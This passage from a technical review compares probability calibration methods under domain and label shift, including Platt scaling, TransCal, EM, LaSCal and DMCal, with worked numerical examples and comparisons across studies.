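Head2Tail and TransCal did better than Platt scaling when Yelp was the source. Moreo suggests that the shift is larger in this case because Yelp's business reviews differ more from film reviews than the two kinds of film review differ from each other.

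Whether a dedicated calibrator helped seems to depend on how much accuracy fell in the new domain. The Yelp classifiers were right about 89 to 94% of the time on Yelp but only 70 to 84% on film reviews. In nine of the 18 combinations, accuracy was at least 6 percentage points lower on the target collection than on the source, and Head2Tail had a better Brier score than Platt scaling in eight of those nine. In the other nine combinations, accuracy rose by up to 4 points or fell by less than 2, and Platt scaling beat all four dedicated calibrators every time. If a model is as accurate in the new domain as in the old one, its source-calibrated confidence is still about right on average, and a further correction mostly adds error.

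EM failed more badly when Rotten Tomatoes was the source. All three collections are half positive, so there was no change in class frequencies to correct. EM's Brier scores for these six combinations were between 0.43 and 0.51, and giving every review the same probability of 0 or 1 would produce a score of about 0.5. EM probably assigned nearly all the reviews to one class, as it can when the source scores are biased. Bias-corrected scaling prevented most of the damage, except for BERT on IMDb reviews, where the Brier score was still 0.384.

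### Label shift on tabular data

For label shift, Moreo resampled the classes in ten tabular datasets and tested four classifiers: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The table shows average ranks among 16 methods, where 1 is best and 8.5 is the middle.

| Calibrator | Rank on ECE | Rank on Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Source Platt scaling | 9.75 | 10.22 |
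| TransCal | 8.80 | 9.83 |
| Head2Tail | 8.50 | 10.14 |
| CPCS | 7.31 | 9.48 |
| LaSCal | 7.11 | 8.99 |
| EM after LaSCal | 7.78 | 8.79 |
| EM | 5.71 | 4.97 |
| EM after bias-corrected scaling | 5.48 | 4.61 |
| DMCal (one of the new methods) | 5.77 | 4.40 |

EM's advantage depended on the classifier. With logistic regression, which is usually fairly well calibrated in the source domain, EM had a lower calibration error than LaSCal on nine of the ten datasets, but with naive Bayes, LaSCal had the lower error on nine. Naive Bayes treats related features as independent evidence, which often pushes its probabilities close to 0 or 1, and prior correction hardly moves such extreme probabilities. On one dataset, where naive Bayes was right only 30% of the time, EM's average squared calibration error was 0.35, with or without bias-corrected scaling, compared with 0.11 for LaSCal.

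### Why calibrating for the target harms EM

Applying LaSCal before EM worsened EM's average rank on ECE from 5.71 to 7.78 in these tests. Moreo suggests that this is because LaSCal sets its temperature to suit the target domain, whereas EM needs probabilities calibrated for the source domain.

Suppose that, in the two-score example, someone has already corrected the scores of 0.8 and 0.2 to the true target rates, 0.941 and 0.5. If EM then treats these as source probabilities, with a source share of 50% positives, its estimate of the target share of positives rises to 100%, and every case ends up with a probability of 1.

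LaSCal changes only the temperature, so it usually causes a smaller error. But on a dataset where 2.1% of source cases are positive, EM's estimates of the share of positives in the target domain, based on logistic regression scores, were off by an average of 4.5 percentage points before LaSCal and 41.2 points after it. TransCal also worsened EM's results in the covariate-shift tests, raising its average Brier score from 0.259 to 0.290.

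### Why LaSCal ranks lower on the Brier score

LaSCal came fourth of the 16 methods on ECE but eighth on the Brier score. The ECE misses errors that cancel within any of its 15 equal-width bins. Suppose half the cases have a true rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and a high temperature gives them scores of 0.51 and 0.49. Both scores fall in the same bin, where the average prediction and the share of positives are both 0.5. The ECE is therefore 0, but the Brier score is 0.242, whereas predicting the true rates would give 0.09.

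Something like this seems to have happened with the nearest-neighbour classifier on the semeion dataset. LaSCal's Brier score was 0.094 and Platt scaling's was 0.051. Neither method normally merges different scores, so their refinement error should be the same and the whole difference of 0.043 should come from calibration. But their binned calibration errors differed by only 0.009.

Sampling noise also adds less to the measured calibration error when scores are compressed. With 250 cases, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected squared calibration error of about 0.010 if its scores are spread evenly over 15 bins, but about 0.003 if they fill only three bins around 0.5. Many of the best results in the study are between 0.005 and 0.010, so small differences among them are weak evidence of which method is better calibrated.

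### Calibration, class frequencies and accuracy

Moreo proves that three problems are equivalent for a two-class classifier in a target domain: calibrating it, estimating the share of positives, and predicting its accuracy. A perfect method for any one would solve the other two. In the two-score example, 68% of target cases score 0.8 and 32% score 0.2, and the true shares of positives in these groups are 0.941 and 0.5.

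- **Calibration gives the class frequencies.** The average calibrated probability is 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80, which is the share of positives.
- **Calibration gives the accuracy.** Predicted positives are right 94.1% of the time and predicted negatives 50% of the time, so overall accuracy is also 80%.
- **Class frequencies give calibration.** Estimating the share of positives separately among the cases with each score gives 0.941 and 0.5, the calibrated probabilities.
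- **Accuracy gives the class frequencies.** The share of positives is the accuracy among predicted positives and one minus the accuracy among predicted negatives.

These results let researchers turn existing estimators of class frequency or accuracy into calibrators. The simplest way is to divide the target cases into bins by score, run the estimator on each bin, smooth the results and draw a line through them.

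The proofs assume an estimator that works on any group of cases, but real estimators do not. Label-shift estimators assume that the target scores are a mixture of the scores of all source positives and all source negatives. That can be true of the whole target sample, but it is not true of the cases in a single bin. This probably explains why calibrators built this way from three good label-shift estimators had average ranks of only 8.8 to 9.2 on ECE.

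DMCal avoids the problem by estimating the share of positives once, from the whole target sample. It makes one histogram of scores for source positives and another for source negatives, each with eight bins. It then finds the share q at which a mixture of the two best matches the target histogram. The calibrated probability in bin i is the positives' part of the mixture:

vᵢ = q · Hᵢ⁺ / (q · Hᵢ⁺ + (1 − q) · Hᵢ⁻),

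where Hᵢ⁺ and Hᵢ⁻ are the shares of source positives and negatives in that bin. For the score of 0.8 in the example, this is 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.941, the same as prior correction. Because DMCal takes the source rates from labelled cases, it does not need the scores to be calibrated beforehand. It had the best average rank on the Brier score, although this result comes from its own developer.

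PacCal, the other new method, had the worst average rank on ECE, 11.71. It takes the linear correction that some estimators use for the overall share of positives and applies it to each score. In the example, this turns 0.8 into 1.33 and 0.2 into −0.33. Their weighted average is the correct 0.80, but neither is a possible probability. PacCal then applies a sigmoid, which gives 0.79 and 0.42.

TransCal gave the best estimates of the share of positives in the covariate-shift tests, which Moreo found surprising. A likely explanation is that the collections were balanced, so moving all the probabilities towards 0.5 also moved their average towards the correct share. In the label-shift tests, where the share varied, TransCal had the worst average rank of 13 methods at estimating it.

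### Platt scaling as the baseline

Moreo's comparison does not include the raw probabilities, so it cannot show whether any calibrator was better than no calibration, or how often one made the probabilities worse. Whether a method did better or worse than Platt scaling does not establish whether it improved on the raw probabilities.

Indirect evidence suggests that the raw probabilities would have done well under covariate shift. One of the two best calibrators in that setting averages the classifier's own probabilities in five bins, then smooths the averages. If each average falls in the middle of its bin, this changes 0.1 to 0.13 and 0.9 to 0.87, and leaves 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 unchanged. These outputs are close to the raw probabilities, and the method's average Brier score was 0.146, the same as Platt scaling's and better than TransCal's 0.150.

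Platt scaling is an easier baseline to beat under label shift. Its intercept matches the average prediction to the source share of positives, which is harmless when every collection is balanced but wrong once the frequencies change. Moreo's use of scikit-learn's version may have weakened it further, because Berta and colleagues found that fitting its sigmoid to probabilities instead of logits made classical tabular models worse.

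### Calibrators that use no target data

Roschewitz and colleagues tested how well models stay calibrated after a shift if the calibrator never sees the target domain. They trained 420 models on eight image tasks, using images that included mammograms, chest X-rays, tissue slides, retinal photographs and wildlife pictures. Some models started from random weights and others from *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on broad collections of data.

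For single models, the most effective change tested was adding the unrelated texture photographs to the calibration set, about one for every ten source images. To see why this can help, suppose a two-class model gives every image, including the textures, a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of source images. Each texture counts as 50% likely to belong to either class, so including the textures lowers the best confidence to (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5)/1.1 = 0.86, a temperature of 1.19. If accuracy falls to 80% in the target domain, the gap between confidence and accuracy is then 6 percentage points instead of 10.

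The same change leaves the model about 4 points underconfident on source images. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of the eight tasks. For models that started from foundation models, temperature scaling with textures still gave the best average of source and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

Changing the training method was almost as effective, even without a calibrator. The method combined label smoothing, which replaces certain labels with slightly uncertain ones, with a penalty on confident predictions. Before post-hoc calibration, it had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two tasks, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. After post-hoc calibration, however, no training method was consistently better than the others.

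Roschewitz and colleagues found that *ensembles*, which average the predictions of several models, were better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever calibrator was used. They combined three models at a time. Calibrating each model before averaging worked better under shift, while calibrating the average worked better on source data. Disagreement between the models is a likely reason. If two models give a class a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.63. Models tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images, so averaging lowers confidence where accuracy is likely to be lower. Fitting a temperature to the averages on source images can partly reverse this reduction in confidence.

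Adding textures often made ensembles worse on both shifted and source data. Averaging may already have lowered their confidence enough. The best overall results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with each model calibrated by ordinary temperature scaling before averaging.

### When source calibration makes a model worse

Calibrating a model on source data helps under shift if the model is overconfident on that data and becomes more overconfident in the new domain. It can do harm for some newer image models, which are underconfident on source data. *Beyond Overconfidence* compared three such models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older designs on ImageNet photographs and on copies corrupted in 19 ways at five levels of severity.

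On clean images, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016. As images became more corrupted, accuracy fell faster than confidence, but the newer models' initial underconfidence partly offset this, so their ECE without calibration went down. Calibrating them on clean images removed that underconfidence. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at severity level four and by 0.034 at level five, and every other calibrator tested also did worse than no calibration.

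For example, if a model has an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 85% in the source domain, calibrating it on source data correctly raises its confidence to 85%. If accuracy then falls to 75% in the target domain and the model's raw confidence stays the same, the raw confidence matches the accuracy, while the calibrated confidence is 10 points too high.

This also happened with real photographs. On a new set collected the same way as ImageNet, source calibration helped ConvNeXt but harmed EVA. On photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them, it harmed both models. On both sets, it still helped the older ResNet and Vision Transformer models.

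These results seem to conflict with those of Roschewitz and colleagues, who found that calibration still helped models built on foundation models. Fine-tuning for a specific task may explain the difference. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, models fine-tuned on skin images, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, showed the usual rise in calibration error with corruption. A simple check is to compare average confidence with accuracy on held-out source data. If the model is underconfident there and accuracy is likely to fall in the new domain, calibrating on source data is risky.

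### Why the results disagree

The results disagree largely because the tests left different amounts of error for a method to correct. TransCal's developers tested networks whose average ECE was still 9 to 29 percentage points after source temperature scaling. In Moreo's tests, on average half of the reviews came from the source collection, and half of the combinations involved little or no loss of accuracy. TransCal can therefore be useful after a large loss of accuracy but do worse than Platt scaling when accuracy falls little or not at all.

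The results for EM depend even more on the data. EM did well in the label-shift tests because resampling the classes ensured that its assumption held, and each sample had 250 cases. When Afrin and Shihab moved language-model graders between real tasks, EM had only 16 target cases, and its assumption was not guaranteed to hold. It worsened the Brier score in about half of the transfers.

The choice of measure matters more for LaSCal. Its developers evaluated it on balanced target data, using a calibration error very similar to the one it minimises. In Moreo's test, LaSCal also improved on source calibration under label shift when measured by ECE, but its advantage was much smaller by Brier score. EM with bias-corrected scaling did slightly better than LaSCal on two of the developers' four datasets and clearly better in Moreo's test.

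Source Platt scaling was hard to beat on balanced review collections, where its intercept was harmless. Afrin and Shihab tested it between tasks with different shares of correct answers and found that it did worse than source temperature scaling overall, and worse than the raw probabilities in about a third of transfers.

PseudoCal, which had the best results on unlabelled images in its developers' tests, was not in Moreo's comparison. SICL's developers tested it against their own method and found that PseudoCal's error rose when the type of image corruption kept changing. Tests by competitors are a useful check on developers' results, although competitors have reason to choose conditions that suit their own method.

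New methods still tend to appear with only their developers' results. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove fine detail from some training images so that the network relies more on shapes. They report a 40% reduction in calibration error on tissue slides from other hospitals. Roschewitz and colleagues used slides from the same collection and found that differences between training methods mostly disappeared after post-hoc calibration, so only the gain that remains after temperature scaling matters.

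The independent comparisons from 2026 did not test real domain shifts on large samples. Berta and colleagues covered nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model, but without any domain shift. Afrin and Shihab tested real shifts and compared proper scores with those of the raw probabilities, but with only 24 test items per domain. A larger test could score raw probabilities, source temperature scaling and the target-based methods on the same real shifts, with thousands of labelled cases in each domain.
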